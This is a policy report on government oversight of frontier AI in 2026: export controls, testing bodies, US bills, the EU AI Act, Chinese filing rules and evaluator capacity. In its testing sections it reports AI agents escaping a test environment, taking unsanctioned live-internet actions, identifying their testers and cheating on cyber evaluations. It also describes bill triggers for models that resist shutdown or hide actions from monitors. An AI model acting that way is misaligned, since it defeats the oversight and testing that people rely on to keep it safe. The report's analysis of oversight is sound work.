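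The administration's next steps relied on pledges and reports. In September Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with the heads of AI companies and called it "morally binding". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The period ends on 12 February 2027.

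The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence official, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders have already told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". The first case they dealt with was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

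CAISI changed as well, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could get test results to decision-makers faster, but it could also put pressure on testers whose findings are inconvenient, much as FAA managers overruled their own specialists on Boeing's aircraft.

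### Is this licensing?

The White House says it does not approve AI model releases. After the news about GPT-5.6, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited section 3(c) of the June order and said any testing or meetings were voluntary.

Adam Conner, of the progressive Center for American Progress, disagrees. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together the steps do, since the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. In his view, the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary "in name only". He also fears that officials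 could use an informal system to favour some companies. But he thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and judicial review.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing" and objects that nobody knows the requirements. According to the post, even the administration does not know what safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

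The White House's description cannot be right for Anthropic. From 12 to 30 June, the company needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5, and in practice it could not sell the model to anyone without one. This was licensing in the ordinary sense, although it applied to only one company, and only briefly.

The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear. OpenAI waited to release the model although no rule required it to, and Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to have approved it. That fits the definition of de facto licensing, but Conner's claim about the threat is harder to establish. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and officials had said in June that they did not plan to extend the export controls to other companies. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway,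 to stay on good terms with the government or because it shared some of the concern.

It is also uncertain whether de facto licensing continued after July. Publishing the framework would help settle this, as would a case in which a developer released a covered model over the government's objection and was not penalized.

### Stopping a model without being able to judge it

The US government got Fable 5 off the market in less than five hours. This shows that it had power over a release, but shows little about how well it could evaluate the model. Lutnick needed a legal claim and a credible threat of punishment. Anthropic did the technical part, which was easy because customers reached the model through servers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. The same letter would have achieved much less if people had already downloaded the model.

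The government took part in testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, but it did not discover the flaw through its own monitoring. It acted on a report from Amazon. Using a good tip is reasonable, but a state with strong monitoring capacity would quickly check how much the tip mattered. The government could have given the same task to Fable 5 and several older models to see whether Fable 5 added anything new. Anthropic says it made that comparison. The government has not said whether it did so before sending the letter.

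A government that cannot yet judge a model has a good argument for pausing it briefly, since a pause can be reversed and the damage from a major cyberattack may be permanent. But somebody still has to decide when to end the pause. Anthropic waited 18 days for an answer. If officials cannot tell strong safeguards from weak ones, their answer will depend on how persuasive the company is.

CAISI had some ability to evaluate safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the old safeguards too, the government's own testers had a higher opinion of Fable 5's protections than the June order suggests. However, this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have a weakness that worries an export control official.

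CAISI's testing also relied on help from the companies. OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington during the tests of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has offered staff, computing power and evaluation tools for future tests. Testers can learn much faster when a developer's engineers help them. But the testing becomes less independent if those engineers also suggest which tests to run and explain away odd results.

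The government showed no sign of replacement-control capacity. Anthropic trained the classifier that ended the dispute and runs it on its customers' requests. OpenAI does the same for GPT-5.6, with a filter that can pause a suspicious answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. If either company's filters had failed and the company could not or would not repair them, nothing on the public record suggests that the government had a substitute. The government could only have switched the model off, which would also have taken it away from the hospitals, banks and utilities that the June order was meant to help defend.

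## What does the law let governments take over?

The US Commerce Department used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. Congress wrote that law to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign buyers, not to decide which AI models Americans may use. A permanent system for testing or licensing models would need a firmer legal basis, which Congress has not yet provided. The European Union and China have both written rules specifically for AI. European officials can mostly act only after a model is released, while Chinese officials act before release.

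### What existing US law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Commerce can impose the requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule, and the Act exempts such decisions from most of the court review that other agencies' decisions face. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the letter to Anthropic as the first time the US had applied export controls directly to model weights. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 would have covered the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

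These powers are strong but poorly suited to overseeing AI. They cover foreigners, so a developer that could reliably check its customers' nationality could keep selling a restricted model to Americans. They generally don't cover published software, so freely downloadable models are largely out of reach. A court might also doubt that a foreigner who sends questions to a model on an American server has received an export, since the weights never leave the server. The Act also gives Commerce no general right to test a model. Commerce could perhaps make testing a condition of a licence, but only for models that need one.

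The Defense Production Act is the other law officials tend to invoke. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, review its main parts and find no good basis for compulsory testing. Title I covers compulsory defence contracts, and Title III offers loans and grants for producing critical goods. Title VII lets the government gather information from companies, including by inspecting their records and property, mainly to find weak points in supply chains the country would need in a war. Ball and Frazier think forcing a company to hand over a model for vetting goes beyond what Title VII was meant to allow. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Act, but it was revoked before the courts could settle how far the Act reaches.

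They dismiss two other candidates, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, more quickly because courts would probably reject the strained readings that both would need.

Existing law is more useful to a government that already has test results. Ball and Frazier point out that if CAISI's voluntary tests showed that a model was about to expose important systems to attack, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could declare a significant incident. The director could then spend money from a recovery fund to help hospitals or local governments find and fix their weaknesses. This would protect people without restricting the developer, but it depends on the developer agreeing to the test. Ball and Frazier argue that developers would agree to two or three weeks of testing to avoid being blamed for an attack.

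### Why a permanent licence probably needs Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), ruling that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old provision of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. A rule requiring companies to get permission before releasing a frontier model would be at least as ambitious, and nothing like it appears in any current statute. Congress has also considered but not passed bills that would create such powers, which courts sometimes take as a sign that the agency doesn't already have them.

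Officials would reply that AI is a matter of national security, where courts usually defer more to the president. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that the doctrine does not apply in that area. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise the president's tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine even though the case concerned foreign trade. A short restriction on one company's models is easier to defend than a licensing system for a whole industry, so the June letter is little evidence of whether Commerce could restrict every developer's models indefinitely.

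Mark and Scher (2025) also conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a statute is needed. They work for two organisations concerned with the dangers of AI and favour requiring approval for releases, so they have no reason to exaggerate the obstacles. They expect delays even after Congress acts, because an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them before the rule binds anyone. By then, the models it was written for may be out of date. Congress can shorten this process, but a rushed rule is easier to overturn in court.

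### Would licensing a model restrict free speech?

Under the First Amendment, US courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until an official approves. A developer could argue that a model is code, that code is expression, and that requiring a licence to release the model is therefore a prior restraint.

The closest precedent also concerned an export licence. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence to publish it. A district court and a panel of appeal judges both agreed with Bernstein that his source code was speech, but the appeal court later withdrew the panel's opinion, and the case never produced a binding rule.

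Mark and Scher think the precedent helps developers less than it seems to. Bernstein's source code communicated ideas to other programmers, whereas compiled code only tells a machine what to do. They class a model's weights with compiled code because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. On this view, the First Amendment probably protects a training algorithm and the text people use a model to write, but not the weights the algorithm produces.

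The fallback argument is that even if courts did treat a model as speech, they could accept a licensing system with the right procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court themselves and prove their case. A statute with published criteria, short deadlines and fast access to a judge would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. The letter to Anthropic had no published standard for lifting the controls and no end date, so it would have been much harder to defend on these grounds.

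The reply is weakest where a licence depends on what the model writes. If an official refused to license a model because it explains too much about viruses, the developer would say that the government was censoring scientific information. The government would answer that it was regulating a tool's ability to help make a weapon, regardless of any opinions in the tool's output. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this question. Classifying AI research, as the United States does with nuclear research, would be much harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow it only if the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

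### Trade secrets and searches

A government tester needs access to things that developers keep secret, such as unreleased weights and the design of safety filters. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that pesticide makers had to give regulators, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. The government may therefore owe a company compensation if it reveals secrets it promised to keep, but not if the company knew when it submitted the data that the government might disclose it. Congress could make developers hand over secrets as a condition of release, as long as it set out beforehand what officials may do with them. Unless the law authorizes it, a federal employee who passes a developer's secrets to an outside expert, or to a foreign body such as UK AISI, may be committing a crime.

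The Fourth Amendment limits how officials can get this material from a company that refuses. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because a hotel had no chance to challenge the demand before facing a penalty. The Court makes exceptions for a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as mining and firearms. AI has no such history, so inspectors who arrived unannounced at a data centre would normally need the company's consent or a warrant. For a routine inspection, a judge can issue a warrant based on a reasonable plan for choosing which sites to visit, without evidence that the company has broken the law.

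### The bills before Congress

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. Its co-sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough that its models' benefits outweigh their catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

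The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Defying an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The bill would also bar federal officials from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, although Commerce might still send an export control letter that gives a different reason.

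Under the emergency power, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a final order, but only if Commerce has already published methods for making one. Commerce can therefore skip the assessment by publishing no methods, which gives it a reason not to develop any. With narrow exceptions, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a developer might wait more than six weeks to see a judge. The June controls on Anthropic lasted less time than that. The developer could get a hearing before court review, but the official who issued the order, or someone that official chose, would run it. Courts that apply the *Freedman* standard may find the wait for a judge too long.

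The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold Commerce could raise but not lower. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and Commerce could not extend the bill to cover it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, covers only emergencies. It would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, order them to do so after certain incidents. These include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through conduct nobody intended. A developer could appeal within 48 hours but would have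 to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the appeal would automatically fail.

The department could not act on a worrying test result, because an incident must already have happened. A flaw like the one Amazon found in Fable 5 would not count as an incident. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and lawyers could argue at length about whether that covers a model that escapes from a test. An OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment the week before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

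The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the government itself test AI models. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. To release a model, a developer would have to take part and hand over what the department asks for, but the model would not have to pass. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for a permanent system, and the programme would run for up to seven years unless Congress renewed it, as LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains. The plan would have to include options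 for handling AI far more capable than people, and the bill lists nationalisation as one of them. Senator Marsha Blackburn included a similar Energy Department programme in a much broader draft AI bill published in March 2026.

The House bill to put CAISI into law is the most modest proposal. It would give the centre a legal basis and authorised funding, so a future president could not simply close it, but developers could still refuse to have their models tested. Under a bipartisan bill on the same subject, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the centre's director, who would oversee evaluations of American and competitors' systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

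| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | If the tester is late | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with private verifiers reviewing the largest | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | The release goes ahead | In a House committee in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody new | Homeland Security, after an incident | No test to wait for | Introduced in July 2026 |
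| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | The law itself, if the developer does not take part | No automatic permission to release | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Blackburn draft | The Department of Energy | As in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | As in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Draft published in March 2026 |
| House CAISI bill | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Nobody | The release goes ahead | Approved by a House committee in June 2026 |
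| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI | Nobody | The release goes ahead without penalty | A company's proposal, not a bill |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The House Science Committee advanced the CAISI bill on 25 June (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee at that point (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, had been pressing for a committee vote that month and for new rules on containing models after the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed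 by then will lapse.

### What happens when the tester is late

Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

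In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology think tank, Khan (2026) examines the proposal closely and calls this evaluation closer to advisory than mandatory. She accepts that there is value in not letting one government office decide what the public may use. But she objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Publishing a bad result may embarrass a company, and a court may later make it pay for the harm, but neither would undo an attack with a biological weapon.

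Suppose five developers each submit a model on the same day. CAISI can test one model at a time, each test takes 15 days, and the deadline is 30 days. CAISI finishes two tests by the deadline, and the other three models go on sale untested. If nobody could release a model without a finished test, CAISI would test all five, but the last developer would wait 75 days. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. With 30 extra days, CAISI would finish four tests, and no developer would wait more than 60 days. Developers could also deliberately make the backlog worse by submitting their models together.

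England's building regulator works under the opposite rule, so its long delays held up construction. An AI developer that had to wait most of a year would probably lobby hard to abolish the test. But the regulator's delays also created strong pressure to hire more specialists, whereas under OpenAI's rule developers would lose nothing if CAISI stayed short of staff. Khan notes that Anthropic published a competing proposal eight days later that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

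### The European Union: request, test, restrict, fine

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, mostly through its AI Office. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission would normally start with Article 91, which lets it demand the technical documents that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a time limit. A provider that answers with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

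Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could spread across the EU. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the Office a formal alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. An American developer could therefore have to accept an EU test even if it had refused one from the US government.

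Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider promises to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

Under Article 101, a provider that refuses any of this can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €40 billion in sales, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. If it saved €50 million by neglecting its duties, a chance of just over 4% of paying the maximum would make the expected fine larger than the savings. A first fine would probably be much smaller, so the chance of being fined would have to be higher to have the same effect.

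Providers can release a model without waiting for approval. They must tell the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, but the model stays on sale while the Commission evaluates it, however long that takes. The Commission's power also depends on providers wanting European customers, since a provider can avoid a recall by not selling in Europe.

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and the provider discuss how the provider is meeting its duties before anyone sends a formal demand. The Act encourages this by allowing a "structured dialogue" before each enforcement step. Providers that have signed the EU's code of practice can expect the Office to concentrate on whether they are following it, while those that haven't can expect more requests for information. Talking first makes sense for an office that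 is still learning, because engineers explain more when they are not preparing for a lawsuit. It also makes the Office hard to judge from outside. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a model off the market under these articles, which could mean either that the dialogues are working or that the Office is not ready to use its powers.

### China: companies test, officials decide

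China's rules apply before the public can use a model. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued in 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any service that can influence public opinion or "mobilise" society. In practice this covers almost any public chatbot. Chinese law distinguishes a filing from a licence, but this filing is a de facto licence because regulators expect a company to complete it before opening the service to the public, and they can decline to accept it.

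The company does most of the testing or pays another organisation to do it. A technical standard of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out how. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It must also ask at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. To check that the model does not refuse too much, the company must ask at least 300 harmless questions, some of them about politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

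The company then submits its report to the local office of the CAC, which passes the application to the national office. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that CAC officials were also testing models from companies including ByteDance and Moonshot with their own questions. The 2023 measures let regulators inspect a service later and make the company explain its training data and algorithms.

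This system gives officials more control over releases than anything in the United States or Europe, but mostly for a different purpose. The 2024 standard tells companies to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. A model could score well on all 31 risks and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a Chinese company could run a dangerous model internally without a filing. The FRONTIER Act would cover that case, at least in an emergency.

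### How far each regime goes

| Regime | Degree of state involvement | When officials can act |
|---|---|---|
| United States, current law | Runs its own tests if the developer agrees, and decides on release where export controls apply | Before or after release |
| United States, under the FRONTIER Act | Receives reports and relies on private verifiers, with an emergency power to decide on release | Before or after release |
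| European Union | Can verify the developer's tests, run its own, and restrict or withdraw a model | Mostly after release |
| China | Decides on release, relying largely on the company's own tests | Before and after release |

No government in the table has a general power to operate a developer's safety controls. The Commission could order a provider to repair a failing filter or withdraw the model, but it could not send in its own engineers to run the filter. The CAC could refuse a filing or demand changes, but it could not run the filter either. The FRONTIER Act comes a little closer, because the Secretary could allow a model to stay in use only while a particular safeguard was working, though the developer would still have to supply that safeguard.

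The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to consider rules for keeping a service going when its safeguards fail. The rules would let the department move hospitals, power companies and other users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That would do less harm than switching everything off, provided the earlier version was safe and the developer had kept it ready to run.

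## What does a government need to test frontier models itself?

European law lets the AI Office test a model against its developer's wishes, but legal power is not enough without people able to do the testing. To test a frontier model itself, a government needs seven things: early access to the right version of the model, specialists, computing power, a secure test facility, knowledge of real threats, tests that are still hard enough, and time before release. Plenty of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another. For example, full access to a model is of little use to testers who have only a few days.

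### Access to the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers. They may get a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and may be able to switch off the filters around it. Grey-box access also lets them train the model further on their own data and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can examine and alter the model's internal calculations.

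Deeper access helps testers find dangers they would otherwise miss. If a model gives the right answer to a short, dangerous question once in 1,000 tries, a tester who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing that answer. With access to the model's output probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely the answer is. Further training can also bring out abilities that the model does not show in ordinary use.

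Testers also need information about the model. If it fails a virology question, they need to know whether it lacks the knowledge or an instruction from the developer stopped it from answering. Details of the training data help them guess what the model has learned, and the developer's test results show which areas nobody has examined.

Developers have reasons to hold some of this back, because an evaluator could leak the weak points of a safety filter or use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts or having testers work on site.

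In the United States, the developer decides how much access to give. Companies can withdraw from their agreements with CAISI at any time, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. A testing body in this position may hesitate to ask for white-box access or to publish an embarrassing result. Access also has to reach the right part of government. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that CISA, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still could not use Claude Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic announced it.

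Even if a law compels developers to give the government access to a model, the version they supply may differ from the one they sell, because they keep changing it until shortly before launch. The government could check by repeating a sample of its tests on the public version, although by then any harm may have begun.

### Time and computing power

The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as long enough for most model evaluations. In 2025 UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems. They can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat those that failed.

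Even a ready-made test can take a week or more to run. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, gives a model six attempts at each of its tasks, or about 1,000 attempts in all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this takes a day in theory but at least one to two weeks in practice, because software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people have to check whether the model cheated. An agency with five days would have to skip some of this work.

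An agency that can't afford enough computing power will tend to find models safer than they are, because a model can often solve harder problems when it may work for longer or try more approaches. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changed which tasks AI agents could do and how fast the most capable models appeared to be improving. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A hostile government that spends more on the same model may discover what an underfunded agency missed.

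Better methods can reduce the cost of testing. UK AISI has published a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the computing power saved where the result is still uncertain.

### Containment and classified knowledge

A test facility has to protect the developer's secrets and the test questions, and it has to contain the model. The UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including trying to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agents had open internet access, and the test had no purpose-built live monitoring.

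Containment also affects how accurate a test is. Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate what a model could do for them. Unless an agency can control exactly which sites a model reaches and stop a run as soon as it goes wrong, it has to run either a dangerous test with internet access or an unrealistic one without it.

Models can also learn about the people testing them. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an open-source agent in an isolated test environment had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite the institute's initial countermeasures. A model that recognises who is testing it may behave better than it would elsewhere, which would make the result misleading.

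Governments know more than private testers about real threats. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators are uniquely able to build national security information into their tests. This information matters because a model's danger depends on what an attacker still lacks. If intelligence showed that a group had obtained a pathogen but could not grow it in quantity, testers could focus on whether the model would help the group grow it. Testers without that intelligence might spend their three weeks testing whether the model helps with obtaining the pathogen.

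Outsiders cannot correct errors in a classified test. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody else with the technical expertise can catch errors. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers for money, but because they depend on the government, they might be less willing to challenge the NSA than to challenge OpenAI.

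### Tests that are still hard enough

A test that every new model passes no longer shows which models are more dangerous. METR's experience shows how quickly this can happen. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), which also presented a larger set. In May, METR added its measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set.

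METR then built harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth per year. If that continued, a public model would manage tasks of about 270 hours by November 2027. METR normally times tasks by paying skilled people to do them. One attempt at a 270-hour task would take a person almost seven working weeks, and METR would want several attempts at each of many tasks.

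METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a government cannot use its figures to judge how fast models are improving at virology. The length of each horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for doubt about how long people need to complete the tasks. A large but plausible error in those times would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time is the more useful number for an agency planning its next set of tests.

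Governments usually hire and budget more slowly than models improve. If an agency took six months to hire an evaluator and three more to train them, models' time horizons would by then be 5.7 times as long as when it advertised the job. Budgets take even longer. The administration wrote its CAISI funding request for the year ending September 2027 before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow about thirtyfold between that announcement and the end of the budget year.

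When IFP estimated what CAISI would need, it assumed that tests, once built, can run "for many years before needing major updates", which would free the engineers who built them for other work. That may be true of tests for whether a Chinese model repeats propaganda, but it looks wrong for tests of cyberattacks and other abilities that are improving fast. If it is wrong, CAISI will need its test builders permanently.

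UK AISI found in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Somebody therefore has to read the record of what a model did before trusting its score, and these records get longer as the tasks do.

### How many specialists, and at what price?

Suppose, for illustration, that an agency tests 20 releases a year and puts eight evaluators on each for 30 calendar days. That makes 20 × 8 × 30 = 4,800 person-days, or about 690 person-weeks. If each evaluator can spend 40 weeks a year on testing, the agency needs about 17 full-time evaluators.

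This works only if developers space out their releases. If the agency has to test four models at once, it needs 32 evaluators. Because each is available for only 40 weeks a year, it would have to employ about 42 to keep 32 on duty year-round. Overlaps are likely, since Fable 5 and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 came out only 17 days apart. If the government had tested each for the 30 days before its release, the two tests would have overlapped by 13 days.

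The calculation also treats evaluators as interchangeable, but a virologist can't fill in for a network-intrusion expert, so an agency with 32 people might still lack the three specialists it needs most.

IFP thinks technical staff would need at least the pay of GS-15, the top grade of the main US civil service scale. It assumes a salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 a year per person with other costs included. At that rate, 17 evaluators would cost about $6 million a year and 42 about $15 million, not counting computing power or the people who write new tests. IFP would pay senior researchers more than the GS-15 maximum, using special pay rules the agency already has.

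A good salary may not be enough to attract researchers if the job is insecure. Collin Burns, the CAISI director who lost the job after four days, had left Anthropic, given up valuable stock and moved across the country to take it, The Next Web reports. The case may discourage other researchers at developers who were considering government work.

UK AISI has had an easier time recruiting. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy let it act like "great startups within government", according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, within about six months of its founding. The EU's AI Office struggled to hire, and in 2025 at least two of its staff moved to UK AISI. Governments therefore compete for these people with one another as well as with developers.

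Borrowing staff is quicker than hiring them. US agencies can lend each other employees, and CAISI also offers guest researcher arrangements, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. IFP considers such temporary assignments a stopgap that could not sustain even a small version of the centre. Borrowed staff leave just as they are becoming most useful, and take their experience with them. Staff lent by a developer may also have to judge their own employer's model or learn a competitor's secrets.

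### CAISSI, UK AISI and the AI Office compared

| | Money | Staff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Enough money for about 43 at IFP's cost per person | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| UK AISI | About $80 million a year | More than three times as many as CAISSI | More than 30 models evaluated in the two years to December 2025 |
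| AI Office | €46.5 million, in 2025 | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit | Power to compel testing since August 2026 |

CAISI's annual allocation is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts the loan, which brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million, and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times that. IFP calculates that the United States, which has a much larger government, would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total public spending. CAISI's $15 million would just about pay for the 42 evaluators in the example, with nothing left for computers, new tests or its work on standards.

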